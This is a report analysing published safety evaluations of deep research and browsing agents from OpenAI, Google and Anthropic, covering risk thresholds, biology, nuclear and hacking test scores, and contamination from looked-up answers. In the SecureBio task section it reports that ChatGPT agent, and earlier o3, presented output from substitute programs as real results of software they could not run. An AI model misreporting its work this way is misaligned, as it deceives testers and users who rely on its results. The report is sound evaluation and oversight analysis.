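# Risk findings published for commercial deep research and browsing agent products

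## The products, the safety reports and the risk thresholds

Deep research products and browsing agents are commercial AI services that use the web on a customer's behalf. A deep research product takes a question, searches and reads many web pages on its own, and returns a report with citations. A browsing agent operates a web browser, clicking, scrolling and typing, to carry out a task such as planning a trip or filling in a form. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released such services since late 2024. They also publish safety reports on the AI models behind these services, in which they assess risks including whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

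A risk rating such as "medium" or "High" means little without its definition. The companies define their levels differently, and both OpenAI and Google rewrote their definitions while the products were on sale.

### How a deep research product works

Google first used the name "deep research" in December 2024, for a feature of its Gemini assistant. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its own deep research on 2 February 2025. The user types a request and may have to answer questions before the product starts. In Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent*, a journalist who wanted a report on how publishers could benefit from the Fediverse (a network of linked social media services) had to answer four. The model then runs searches, opens the results, reads text, images and PDF files, and adjusts its search when it finds something unexpected. It can also run short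 programs to analyse data. Finally, it writes a report with citations to specific passages in the sources. OpenAI said in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that the whole job takes 5 to 30 minutes and uses hundreds of sources, and claimed that a person would need many hours to do it.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes how the company trained an early version of o3 to search the web. o3 is one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps in text before they answer. OpenAI gave the model browsing tasks, had another model grade its attempts against a known answer or a marking scheme, and reinforced the behaviour that earned good grades.

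*Build with Gemini Deep Research* (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025) describes much the same loop at Google, in which the agent formulates queries, reads the results, works out what is still missing and searches again. It announces a rebuilt version of the agent that runs on the Gemini 3 Pro model. Google opened this version to outside developers on 11 December 2025. Both companies report that their products do better with more time to search. Anthropic gave its assistant, Claude, a comparable Research feature in April 2025.

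### Browsing agents, and the product that joined the two

OpenAI previewed a browsing agent called Operator in January 2025, shortly before it launched deep research, according to GDN Online's *OpenAI launches new AI tool to facilitate research tasks*. This kind of agent receives an image of a web page, chooses a click or keystroke, receives an image of the result, and repeats the cycle until it finishes the task or hands control back to the user.

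OpenAI's deep research could analyse material in depth and write long reports, but it could not use a website's controls to narrow down results or reach pages behind a login. Operator could do those two things but not in-depth analysis or long reports. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI combined the two in ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), it has a visual browser, a faster text-only browser, a terminal (a command line for running code, with limited network access) and connections to the user's accounts, such as email. These all share one virtual computer, so the agent can download a file in the browser, process it in the terminal and open the result in the browser.

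ChatGPT agent, which combines Operator and deep research, scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of finding hard-to-find facts on the web. That is 17.4 percentage points higher than deep research alone. OpenAI kept the older deep research as a separate option and said it would close Operator's own site within weeks. It has since marked the agent's launch post as outdated. Anthropic's browsing agent, Claude for Chrome, began in August 2025 as a pilot with a thousand paying subscribers.

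### Why the web matters to this risk

A language model without web access can draw only on what it learned in training. Much of the biology relevant to making a weapon is public but scattered across many papers, some of them obscure. A product that reads the web can find this information, compare it and combine it into one answer, even for someone who would not have known where to look.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that eight people from SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risk, tried a version of the agent that OpenAI had trained without refusals. They judged it roughly equal to o3 on tasks that gain little from reading across several sources, and better than o3 on tasks that gain a lot. They thought some of what the agent added would be new and particularly useful to a malicious actor.

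Everything such a product finds on the open web was already public, so a sensible threshold has to compare the AI's user with somebody who already has a search engine. The product adds labour, and judgment about what to look for and which of two conflicting sources to believe. The early products were weak on judgment. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that deep research may fail to tell authoritative information from rumour and often conveys too much confidence. A novice is badly placed to catch such errors, so the weakness probably lowered the risk in 2025, but nobody should count on it lasting.

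Web access also makes safety test results harder to interpret. If a model finds the answers online, its score rises without showing whether it could have solved the problems itself. OpenAI calls this contamination, a term that also covers answers that were in the training data. The remedies are to block sites that hold the answers and to write new, unpublished questions. If browsing raises the score on unpublished questions, it has helped the model solve them, because the model can find useful background online but not the answers. This distinction fits weapons research less well, because a dangerous fact is just as useful to someone seeking it whether the model worked it out or looked it up.

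### Who writes the reports, and what the test terms mean

The companies write these reports themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic call them system cards, and Google calls them model cards. A typical card describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and the risk level the company assigned. Outside groups may run tests at the company's invitation, but they do not set the risk level. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for severe risks, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

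The central term in these reports is uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with the AI than with the other resources available. Measuring it directly requires two groups of people, one with the AI and one without. That is slow and expensive, so most of the tests put questions to the model alone and compare its score with an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same questions. Such a score does not reliably show uplift, because a model may beat the specialists on written troubleshooting questions while a beginner may still lack the manual skill to carry out its advice.

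"Novice" has no common definition. It broadly means a person without specialist training in the field, but OpenAI uses it for anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", which presumably includes many biology students. OpenAI's definition excludes people who have never studied science.

Companies also test more than one version of a model. For deep research, OpenAI tested the post-mitigation version that customers got and a pre-mitigation version, a research-only model that never received the safety training for launch. For ChatGPT agent, it used a helpful-only model, trained not to refuse. A refusal scores zero whether or not the model knows the answer. A low score on the released version therefore shows that the refusals worked during the test, while the version without refusals gives a better idea of what an attacker would get by breaking through them. Even that score is a minimum,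 because better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out abilities that the testers missed, as OpenAI warns in both cards.

### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI assessed deep research under the first, "beta" edition of its Preparedness Framework. The framework had four ratings (low, medium, high and critical) for each of four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN). After mitigation, a model had to rate medium or below for OpenAI to release it, and high or below for OpenAI to develop it further. In biology, a model rated medium if it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and high if it could meaningfully help novices create one.

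Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, dropped the low and medium levels and kept High and Critical. A model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" here means beyond what they could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model has Critical capability if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once someone connects it to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI tests mainly for biology and applies those results to chemistry too, reasoning that biological threats could do more harm.

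The release rules changed along with the labels. Under the beta, OpenAI could release a model if safeguards brought its rating down from high to medium. Under version 2, safeguards don't lower a High rating, but OpenAI may release the model once it judges that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough. In July 2025, OpenAI applied the High level to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent met the definition of High.

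### Google's levels

Google's risk thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). They are the minimum capabilities at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. In version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2025) set the CBRN level at a model that could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind added that it was unclear how far any CCL would translate into real-world harm.

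Seven months later, version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) changed the wording. In this version, a model reaches the level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in certain reference scenarios, resulting in additional expected harm "at severe scale". A footnote specifies that the harm is additional relative to a baseline without generative AI. The framework mentions the scenarios but does not include them. Google assesses the model, and tries to cover later products by testing it with the kinds of added tools those products are likely to have.

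Google sets an alert threshold below each CCL, a result that signals the CCL may be reached before the next full assessment. A model that meets the alert threshold has not reached the CCL, but Google must look more closely and draw up a response plan. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says the plan can include updating the alert threshold if Google finds that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable. It also adds a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, for CBRN attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm".

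### Anthropic's level, and how the three compare

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of stricter safeguards against theft and misuse of a model, which Anthropic first activated in May 2025. Under the 2025 wording of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model needs these safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them.

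| Level | Whom the AI helps | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 (September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |
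| Anthropic, trigger for ASL-3 (2025) | People with a basic technical background | Create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | No baseline in the definition; the internet alone in its trials |

OpenAI and Anthropic define a potential attacker by what the person knows, while Google defines one by what the actor can afford. A well-funded group with no biologists might therefore meet Google's definition but not OpenAI's. A biology graduate with no money would meet both. Google's threshold also refers to expected harm, which rises if an attack becomes even slightly more likely, whereas OpenAI's requires that the model enable a novice to create the threat. A product could therefore meet one company's threshold but not another's, and there is no formula for converting between them.

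OpenAI's and Google's baselines are more similar. In both, the comparison person has an ordinary search engine but no chatbots. A product can therefore cross either company's risk threshold even if it adds nothing to what a rival already sells. When Google later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, however, it may consider that similarly capable models are already public with few safeguards.

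None of the definitions includes a number. The company's own reviewers decide how much help is "meaningful", or how much harm is "severe scale" in Google's sense, and Google says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

### The main reports by date

- **4 February 2025:** Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 2.0.
- **25 February 2025:** OpenAI's system card for deep research, about three weeks after the launch.
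- **15 April 2025:** OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2.
- **16 April 2025:** OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, the first under version 2. OpenAI placed neither model at High.
- **April 2025:** Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- **22 May 2025:** Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, on the day it activated ASL-3.
- **17 July 2025:** OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent.
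- **August 2025:** Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.
- **22 September 2025:** Google's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0.
- **November 2025:** Google's Frontier Safety Framework report on Gemini 3 Pro.
- **17 April 2026:** Google's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1.

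## Deep research, February 2025: rated medium and close to high

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated deep research medium in all four categories of the company's old framework. Medium was the highest rating that still permitted release, and no OpenAI model had reached it in cybersecurity before. The ratings start from what OpenAI calls indicators, which are test scores linked to particular risk levels. When a score reaches or nears the threshold for a level, the group examines the data more closely before deciding, so a high score alone doesn't determine the rating.

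OpenAI rated deep research medium for biological risk, but warned that several of its tests showed its models to be "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It expected models to cross that line in the near future, which would have meant a high rating. The credibility of this warning depends on the test scores, which web access had made harder to interpret. The hacking tests show this problem most clearly.

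### Hacking contests and looked-up answers

A model that can search the web during a test can find the answers online, even if they were kept out of its training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) credits Han and colleagues (2025) with the first formal account of this kind of contamination.

OpenAI ran into the problem with capture-the-flag contests. In these contests, organisers hide a string of text, the "flag", in a deliberately vulnerable computer system, and players have to break in to get it. Having the flag proves that a player broke in, unless they read it in someone's account of the contest.

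OpenAI took over 100 challenges from public contests and sorted them into high-school, college and professional level. It chose only challenges that came with at least a rough solution, so many of the solutions were probably online. The model got a Linux computer with common hacking tools and made 16 attempts at each challenge. OpenAI's main measure was the share of challenges that the model solved at least once in 12 attempts. These are the scores for the version that customers got:

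| Level | 12 tries, no browsing | 12 tries, browsing | One try, browsing | One try, browsing, looked-up runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

OpenAI concluded that browsing may not meaningfully improve the model's hacking ability, and that contamination accounted for most of the large rise in its 12-try scores. In many attempts, the model had found crucial steps, or the flag itself, in an old write-up of the same challenge. OpenAI removed those attempts and recalculated using single-try scores, because some challenges no longer had 12 usable attempts. The success rates with browsing were then within the margin of error of the rates without it.

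Scoring the best of 12 tries makes contamination look larger than scoring a single try. If the model finds the write-up in one try out of ten, the chance that it finds it at least once in 12 tries is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. With occasional lucky searches, the model can therefore solve most of a set of challenges it would otherwise fail, which is probably why the college score jumped from 55% to 91%.

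### Whether the filter distorts the result

OpenAI must have thrown out a lot of data. Pooling all the attempts at one level gives *s* = *f r* + (1 − *f*) *s′*, where *s* is the success rate before filtering, *s′* is the rate afterwards, *f* is the share of attempts removed and *r* is the success rate among the removed attempts. The share *f* is smallest if every removed attempt had succeeded (*r* = 1). In that case, OpenAI removed about 9% of the high-school attempts, 29% of the college attempts and 14% of the professional ones. If some of the removed attempts had failed despite the hints, the shares are larger.

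The removed attempts weren't a random sample, so 39% could be too high or too low. A model is more likely to look for a write-up when it is stuck. If that is what happened, the filter removed mostly attempts at hard challenges, and 39% is too high. But popular challenges attract more write-ups and may also be easier. In that case, the filter removed attempts at easy challenges, including some that the model would have solved anyway, and 39% is too low. OpenAI doesn't break down the removed attempts by challenge, so nobody outside the company can tell which effect was stronger.

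The comparison with the no-browsing scores is also less reliable, because those scores still cover every attempt at every challenge. A cleaner experiment would leave browsing on, block the pages that contain solutions, and rerun every attempt. OpenAI said it was working on blocking such pages and on classifiers to measure how much contamination remained.

Filters also miss some leaks, and any that OpenAI's filter missed would have made the browsing score too high. Some of OpenAI's cases were obvious, such as when the model opened a published solution and copied the flag. In others, it found part of a write-up or the challenge's source code without having searched for a solution. Sometimes it searched for a solution but found a write-up of a different challenge, which OpenAI reasonably does not count as contamination. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* criticises an earlier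 detection method that only checked whether a model had visited Hugging Face, a site that hosts many test datasets. Leaks range from background about a question to the answer itself, and checking web addresses can't distinguish between them.

A result "within the margin of error" also doesn't show that there was no effect. With just over 100 challenges split across three levels, the test could miss a real gain of several points. OpenAI's margins reflect only chance variation between repeated attempts at the same challenges, and the company warns that they can be too narrow for small sets of questions. OpenAI's reading of the data is plausible, and it was right to state it cautiously.

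### Whether a looked-up answer should count

The filter makes sense for measuring how well the model solves problems. Someone worried about misuse might ask why OpenAI should exclude help the model looked up, since it could still be useful to a person trying to cause harm.

Whether looking up an exploit online counts as evidence of risk depends on the rating. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rates a model medium in cybersecurity if it makes skilled attackers markedly more productive, for example by saving more than half their time, on tasks such as turning a known exploit into an attack. Known exploits are often on the web, and a model that finds the right one has helped the attacker. A high rating requires the model to find and develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or to carry out a whole operation on its own from a detailed strategy.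 Undiscovered weaknesses have no write-ups online, so success through lookup is poor evidence that a model can find and develop such exploits.

A copied flag is useless outside the contest, so the fairest score for misuse would exclude copied flags but count the cases in which the model found a method and applied it. OpenAI excluded both and published no such score.

This uncertainty doesn't change the rating, because the model met the medium threshold without any browsing and missed the high threshold even when OpenAI counted every success that used a looked-up answer. The card's text gives no number for either threshold, so readers have to trust OpenAI on how wide the gap was.

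Contests are also easier than attacks. The player has one clear task and a hint, and knows a weakness exists. A real intruder has to link several weaknesses over a long operation while avoiding detection. OpenAI cited these differences when it judged that releasing deep research posed no significant risk to the general public. It made this judgment even though the model had scored nearly three times as high as o1, an earlier reasoning model, on college challenges without browsing.

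OpenAI promised more realistic tests. Its April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini reported on two simulated networks, and none of the company's models could break through either one, unaided or with hints. The security firm Pattern Labs also tested o3 on its own challenges. The model solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The firm concluded that o3 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help.

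Models have since far surpassed these scores. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in elite hacking competitions. It came 25th in one of that year's hardest, ahead of 93% of the humans. Live contests are a good way to avoid contamination because their solutions normally appear only afterwards. In 2026, Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, tested a later OpenAI model in the same three skill areas as o3. That model solved all 22 of the firm's medium and hard challenges at least once, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

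From April 2025, OpenAI took a simpler approach and reported contest scores only without browsing, because a browsing model could look up the answers. For the *ChatGPT Agent* card, it also replaced the challenges with a newer, harder set, on which models scored roughly 30 to 50% lower. Scores without browsing isolate the model's own skill, but they don't measure the browsing product that customers were paying for.

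### Biology: the scores and the experts

OpenAI reported results from six biology tests of deep research. One, which has no single overall score, is a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. OpenAI wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents. Another AI model marked the answers, after OpenAI had checked its marking against a biosecurity expert's. Without browsing, the pre-mitigation version of deep research scored above 20% in every category. The released version scored 0% on all the physical steps because it reliably refused to answer. OpenAI judged that the test was approaching saturation, the point at which stronger and weaker models can no longer be distinguished by their scores.

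The other five tests have short or multiple-choice answers. The scores below belong to the released version unless the table says otherwise.

| Test | With browsing | Without browsing | Human baseline | Questions published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55% (62% pre-mitigation) | — | 40%, average | No |
| BioLP-Bench | Above 38.4% | 2 points apart from the browsing score | 38.4%, experts | Yes |
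| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 28% | 27% | 42%, median expert; 54%, expert consensus | In an earlier form |
| Tacit knowledge | 72% | 68% | 63%, 80th-percentile PhD; 80%, expert consensus | No |
| WMDP Biology | 90% | 87% | None given | Yes |

Web access made little difference in most of these tests. It added three points on WMDP Biology, a set of 1,520 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and one point on ProtocolQA, or one question out of 108. OpenAI took the small gaps on the published tests as a sign that the model had not been finding the answers online, which seems right. The small gaps also point to a weakness in the tests. The product's strength is reading many sources and combining them, but the tests consist of short, self-contained questions that give the model little reason to search, so they can't reveal much about the danger of searching.

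Virology is the exception. SecureBio supplied 350 unpublished questions, with text and images, about laboratory work that had gone wrong, and OpenAI said that browsing improved the scores without contaminating them. The pre-mitigation version scored 62%, 21 points above GPT-4o, an older model that had itself beaten the average human with about 41%. OpenAI doesn't say what training those humans had, and the comparison with them does little to show which models are dangerous, because every model scored higher than they did.

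The tacit knowledge test looks more worrying. Gryphon Scientific helped write the questions, whose answers are supposed to be obscure to outsiders. Some require knowing people in the field, and others require having tried the procedure. Deep research beat a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile but did not beat the experts' consensus answers. The multiple-choice format probably helps a model with no hands-on experience, since a test-taker can rule out wrong answers without being able to produce the right one. OpenAI gives scores of 68% and 72% for the model "with and without browsing", which read literally means that browsing lowered the score, but then reports a 4% gain from browsing. The table follows the second statement.

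ProtocolQA is the best evidence against a higher rating, because the model has to write its own answer. OpenAI gave it laboratory protocols containing deliberate, serious errors, described the failed result, and asked how to fix the procedure. Nineteen PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience took the same test. Deep research scored well below their median, which suggests it was a poor laboratory adviser.

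The 28% score is probably too low an estimate of what the model could do. The released version of deep research got that score, the best in the test, and the pre-mitigation version did worse. A version without the added safety training should have fewer reasons to refuse, so its lower score suggests that OpenAI had not elicited its full ability. Two months later OpenAI reported 43% for a browsing version of o3 trained not to refuse, one point above the median expert. In July, after OpenAI did more work to remove contamination, the same model's score fell below the median expert's 42%.

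All six of these tests are about biology, although the category also covers chemistry. OpenAI says it also ran a set of chemistry questions but doesn't give the result, so it has published almost no evidence for the chemical half of the rating.

### New threats, and the average novice

OpenAI also asked biosecurity experts from Signature Science to try to devise new biological threats using the pre-mitigation version of the model. They found it meaningfully better than o1 at this kind of reasoning. They thought o1 was good at collecting relevant knowledge, while deep research could connect separate sources and apply the ideas in a new way. Deep research still produced no answer they considered both new and technically feasible, and none of the 31 scenarios they analysed reached high or critical.

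Thirty-one scenarios is a small sample. If the model reached the high level in 9% of such scenarios, a set of 31 would still include no high-level results about one time in twenty. That calculation also assumes the scenarios were a random sample of what a determined expert might try, which they were not.

A different group of experts, who had access to both versions of the model and saw the test results, then considered whether it could help novices. They indicated that deep research would not "fully" enable the average novice to create a biological threat. OpenAI acknowledged that these experts' use of the model was limited, and it doesn't report how many took part. Their conclusion doesn't rule out partial help that is still dangerous, and someone who sets out to build a weapon is unlikely to be an average novice.

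### Nuclear and radiological tests

OpenAI ran two multiple-choice tests on nuclear and radiological subjects. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security researcher at MIT, wrote the questions for both, and neither set is online. On 222 questions about nuclear engineering, deep research with browsing scored three points above o1, and every model except GPT-4o did about equally well. On 87 harder questions that required expert knowledge and calculation, deep research scored highest, at 74%. OpenAI gives no expert baseline for either test, so it's hard to know whether 74% is alarming.

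OpenAI concluded that the model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. It said that it had used no classified information and so could not assess certain steps, and that a full evaluation would need the US Department of Energy. Its more persuasive argument is that fissile material is hard to get, because states guard it tightly and the plants that produce it are expensive and hard to hide. That argument is much weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and need no fissile material.

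### Medium for experts, nearly high for novices

OpenAI rated deep research medium in biology because it could help experts. Under the 2023 framework, a high rating covered help to novices and also enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat. Novices here meant "anyone with basic training in a relevant field", and OpenAI gave an introductory university biology course as an example of that training.

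All six tests put questions to the model alone, so none measured how much it helps experts. The framework's sample scorecard had outlined trials that would measure uplift directly, in which professionals and undergraduates do a planning task with a search engine, either with or without the model. OpenAI reported no such trial for deep research.

The reported scores are at least as relevant to novices as to experts. Specialists can already work out why an experiment failed, so they gain relatively little from a model that can do the same. Beginners lack that skill, so if good troubleshooting scores support a medium rating, they are also some evidence for a high one. The ProtocolQA score, which soon rose, counted against a high rating, as did the opinion of experts who had spent a limited time with the model. So did the manual skill that laboratory work demands, which none of these tests could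 measure.

The medium rating was defensible on this evidence because OpenAI had not shown that any novice could succeed with the model's help. The warning is better supported than the rating because it is a weaker claim and is consistent with the model scoring higher than most PhD scientists on one unpublished test and well below them on another.

The warning also raised the question of whether the framework allowed the release. The framework restricted deployment if OpenAI's models "reach (or are forecasted to reach)" high risk before mitigation, and OpenAI had just forecast that models would do so in the near future. OpenAI was probably right to read the rule as allowing the release, because it forbids deploying "that model" and the company expected later models to reach high risk. Even if the forecast did trigger the restriction, OpenAI could have released deep research once safeguards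 had brought its risk back to medium. The same forecast language applied to protecting models from theft, and OpenAI said it had strengthened its security and was investing more in safeguards.

OpenAI did not specify what score or finding would show that a model had moved from "on the cusp" to high. In April 2025 it repeated the warning almost word for word for o3 and o4-mini, and rated both models below high, as it had deep research.

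## ChatGPT agent, July 2025: the biology tests and what they showed

By July 2025, OpenAI had warned twice that its models were close to helping novices create a known biological threat. ChatGPT agent added a browser and a terminal to what deep research could do. To assess it, OpenAI reused four of the question sets from its deep research tests, asked outside biologists to try the agent on longer tasks, and ran a quiz experiment with people who weren't biologists. On the question sets, the agent did about as well as o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in April. The biologists saw a bigger difference, mainly in tasks that involved a lot of reading.

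### The question sets

On the long questions about creating a biological threat, the agent and o3, both with browsing, scored above 20% at every stage. The human expert baseline is roughly 20%, according to Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a paper by OpenAI researchers. Deep research had already passed 20% at every stage in February, so the test is of little use for measuring what changed between then and July.

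On SecureBio's unpublished virology questions, a helpful-only agent with browsing scored no higher than earlier models, all of which had scored above the average human.

Wallace and colleagues describe SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) as an updated version of the same set. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on VCT questions from their own specialities, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the VCT questions without images. A model that matches o3 is therefore well ahead of the average specialist at answering such written questions.

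ChatGPT agent came first among OpenAI's models on only one test, ProtocolQA, which asks for written corrections to faulty laboratory procedures. It still scored below the median expert's 42%. It also ranked first only because OpenAI had removed more contamination; otherwise, o3's earlier score of 43% would have beaten it.

The corrected scores are less informative about the product because OpenAI blocks certain websites during this test, including one that hosts laboratory protocols. A customer's agent could presumably open those sites.

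ChatGPT agent scored below the higher of OpenAI's two human baselines on ProtocolQA, 54%, which OpenAI has described in different ways. The agent's system card describes it as the experts' consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The second description is perhaps right, because the consensus on a multiple-choice test is the answer most experts picked, but a consensus among free-text answers is much harder to identify.

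On the tacit knowledge questions, every model that OpenAI tested scored, like deep research, above the 80th-percentile PhD scientist and below the experts' consensus. Browsing raised scores somewhat. But GPT-4o had already scored 69% on what appears to be the same set, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). OpenAI took GPT-4o's most common answer out of ten tries, which usually gives a higher score than a single try, so the comparison with later models is rough. Even so, GPT-4o did about as well as deep research, which makes the test a poor measure of what deep research or its successor added.

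In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a better test, TroubleshootingBench. PhD scientists wrote down procedures that they had used in the laboratory and that don't appear online, then described what happens when somebody gets a particular step wrong. The model has to find the mistake. The test has 52 procedures, and 12 other PhD scientists took it to provide a baseline. OpenAI said it would treat a score matching the 80th-percentile expert's as an indicator of risk. The agent's card contains no result from this test.

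OpenAI does not claim anywhere in that card that the scores reached the High threshold. It did make this claim about a later model with additional training in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* states that the biological and chemical evaluations "met our threshold for High capability".

### SecureBio's hand-picked questions

SecureBio's eight assessors used a helpful-only version of the agent through the ordinary chat interface. Because they entered the questions by hand, they could ask only a few dozen. To test whether the agent could answer questions that o3 could not, they chose "hard" questions that o3 had answered correctly no more than three times in ten runs. They added "control" questions that o3 and other leading models always got right. At least one human expert had answered each question correctly.

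| Test | What it covers | Questions chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 15 hard, 10 control | Answered the control questions and failed the hard ones, like o3 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with high-risk human pathogens | 5 hard, 5 control | Below o3, after a change in the product |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | General work in molecular and cell biology | 5 hard, 5 control | Below o3, after a change in the product |
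| World-Class Biology | Expertise that very few scientists have | 10 that depend on searching the literature | 4 correct; o3 averaged 1.5 |

Five of the ten virology control questions were easy for o3 but not for the other models, so the agent had at least kept o3's particular strengths. It failed all 15 hard questions. A model that could answer 18% of such questions would get at least one of 15 right about 95% of the time, so SecureBio could have missed a small improvement over o3 in virology, but probably not a large one.

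The results in the two middle rows of the table are close to worthless because the agent's behaviour apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it. It had been working through long chains of searches, reasoning and code, but it began to answer after a single step of reasoning that usually lasted about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's. OpenAI reports no repeat of either test. This is a serious gap because the human pathogen test is the one closest to the threat OpenAI was worried about. The episode shows that a product can become much weaker or stronger when the company changes how long the model works on an answer, so a test result applies only to the settings used in that test.

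For the World-Class Biology test, experienced biologists wrote questions based on their own experiments. SecureBio picked ten whose answers appear in a single publication or have to be put together from a specific group of publications. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

Could a model no better than o3 have got four by luck? Suppose it has a 15% chance of answering each question, which gives o3's average of 1.5 out of 10. It would then get none right 19.7% of the time, one right 34.7%, two right 27.6% and three right 13.0%. These add up to 95%, and the remaining 5% is the chance of four or more:

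P(*X* ≥ 4) = 1 − (0.197 + 0.347 + 0.276 + 0.130) ≈ 0.05

This calculation assumes that o3's true average is 1.5 and that all ten questions are equally hard for it. SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually failed, and o3 may have been unlucky on some of them. If the average of 1.5 comes from the same runs that SecureBio used to choose the questions, o3 would probably do a little better on a fresh attempt. With a true average of 2, it would get four or more right about 12% of the time. The questions may also differ in difficulty. If o3 could answer half of them 30% of the time and the other half never, its average would still be 1.5, but its chance of getting four or more right would fall to about 3%.

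The gain is probably real. It appeared on questions that SecureBio had chosen because they depend on searching the literature, where better research skills should help. SecureBio's virologists noticed the same strength when they used the agent freely. The size of the gain is uncertain, because four correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

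In April 2026, SecureBio put all 96 questions in this test to a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at least ten times and reported a score of 53.2%, give or take 0.6 points. GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 63.2% on the questions it didn't refuse. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 68%, above every human expert who had taken the test, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio had picked the ChatGPT agent's ten questions partly because o3 had failed them, so the agent's score of four out of ten isn't comparable with these figures.

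### Tasks and red-teaming

SecureBio also gave the agent three computer tasks. The first was a DNA design exercise that required writing code, and the agent got a perfect score in nearly every run. It partly succeeded on a simulated task about obtaining a pathogen, and got past an error that had commonly stopped earlier models.

The agent failed the third task, which called for specialist protein-design software. It couldn't install or run the software, so it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the software's real results. o3 had misled testers in the same way after similar failures. A novice would probably build on the invented results, though an expert might notice they were invented, so in 2025 this weakness made the agent less useful to attackers and to everyone else.

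Later models have largely overcome the technical obstacle. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol could rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and that its versions recovered 82% of the originals' performance on average.

Two of SecureBio's virologists, who had six and ten years of laboratory experience with dangerous human viruses, then spent about ten hours probing the agent. Its citations and links were more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. It could also handle a multi-part request in one conversation, covering background, experimental design and practical help. The virologists thought this gave a clearer path to potential harm.

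SecureBio's red-teaming also indicated that the agent was more accurate than o3 at identifying the courses of action that would cause the most harm for the least effort. This may be its most worrying finding, because the main weakness of the early products had been poor judgment about what to look for and what to believe. But OpenAI gives no scores for this part of the assessment, and ten hours of testing with two experts, though enough to reveal such an ability, is far too little to establish how reliable it is.

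### Seven experts and a persistent novice

OpenAI separately invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each trying potentially dangerous tasks with a helpful-only agent. They filled out a survey about how well the agent did, how much it would help different kinds of user, and how it compared with other models and resources they knew.

The experts rated the agent's success at about 7.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. This score reflects their opinions and doesn't mean that the agent completed 77% of the tasks. The agent came close to a specialist's level when it retrieved information, solved laboratory problems or answered questions about biology. It did worse at taking actions, such as operating biological design tools. The experts also ran into incomplete answers and technical glitches.

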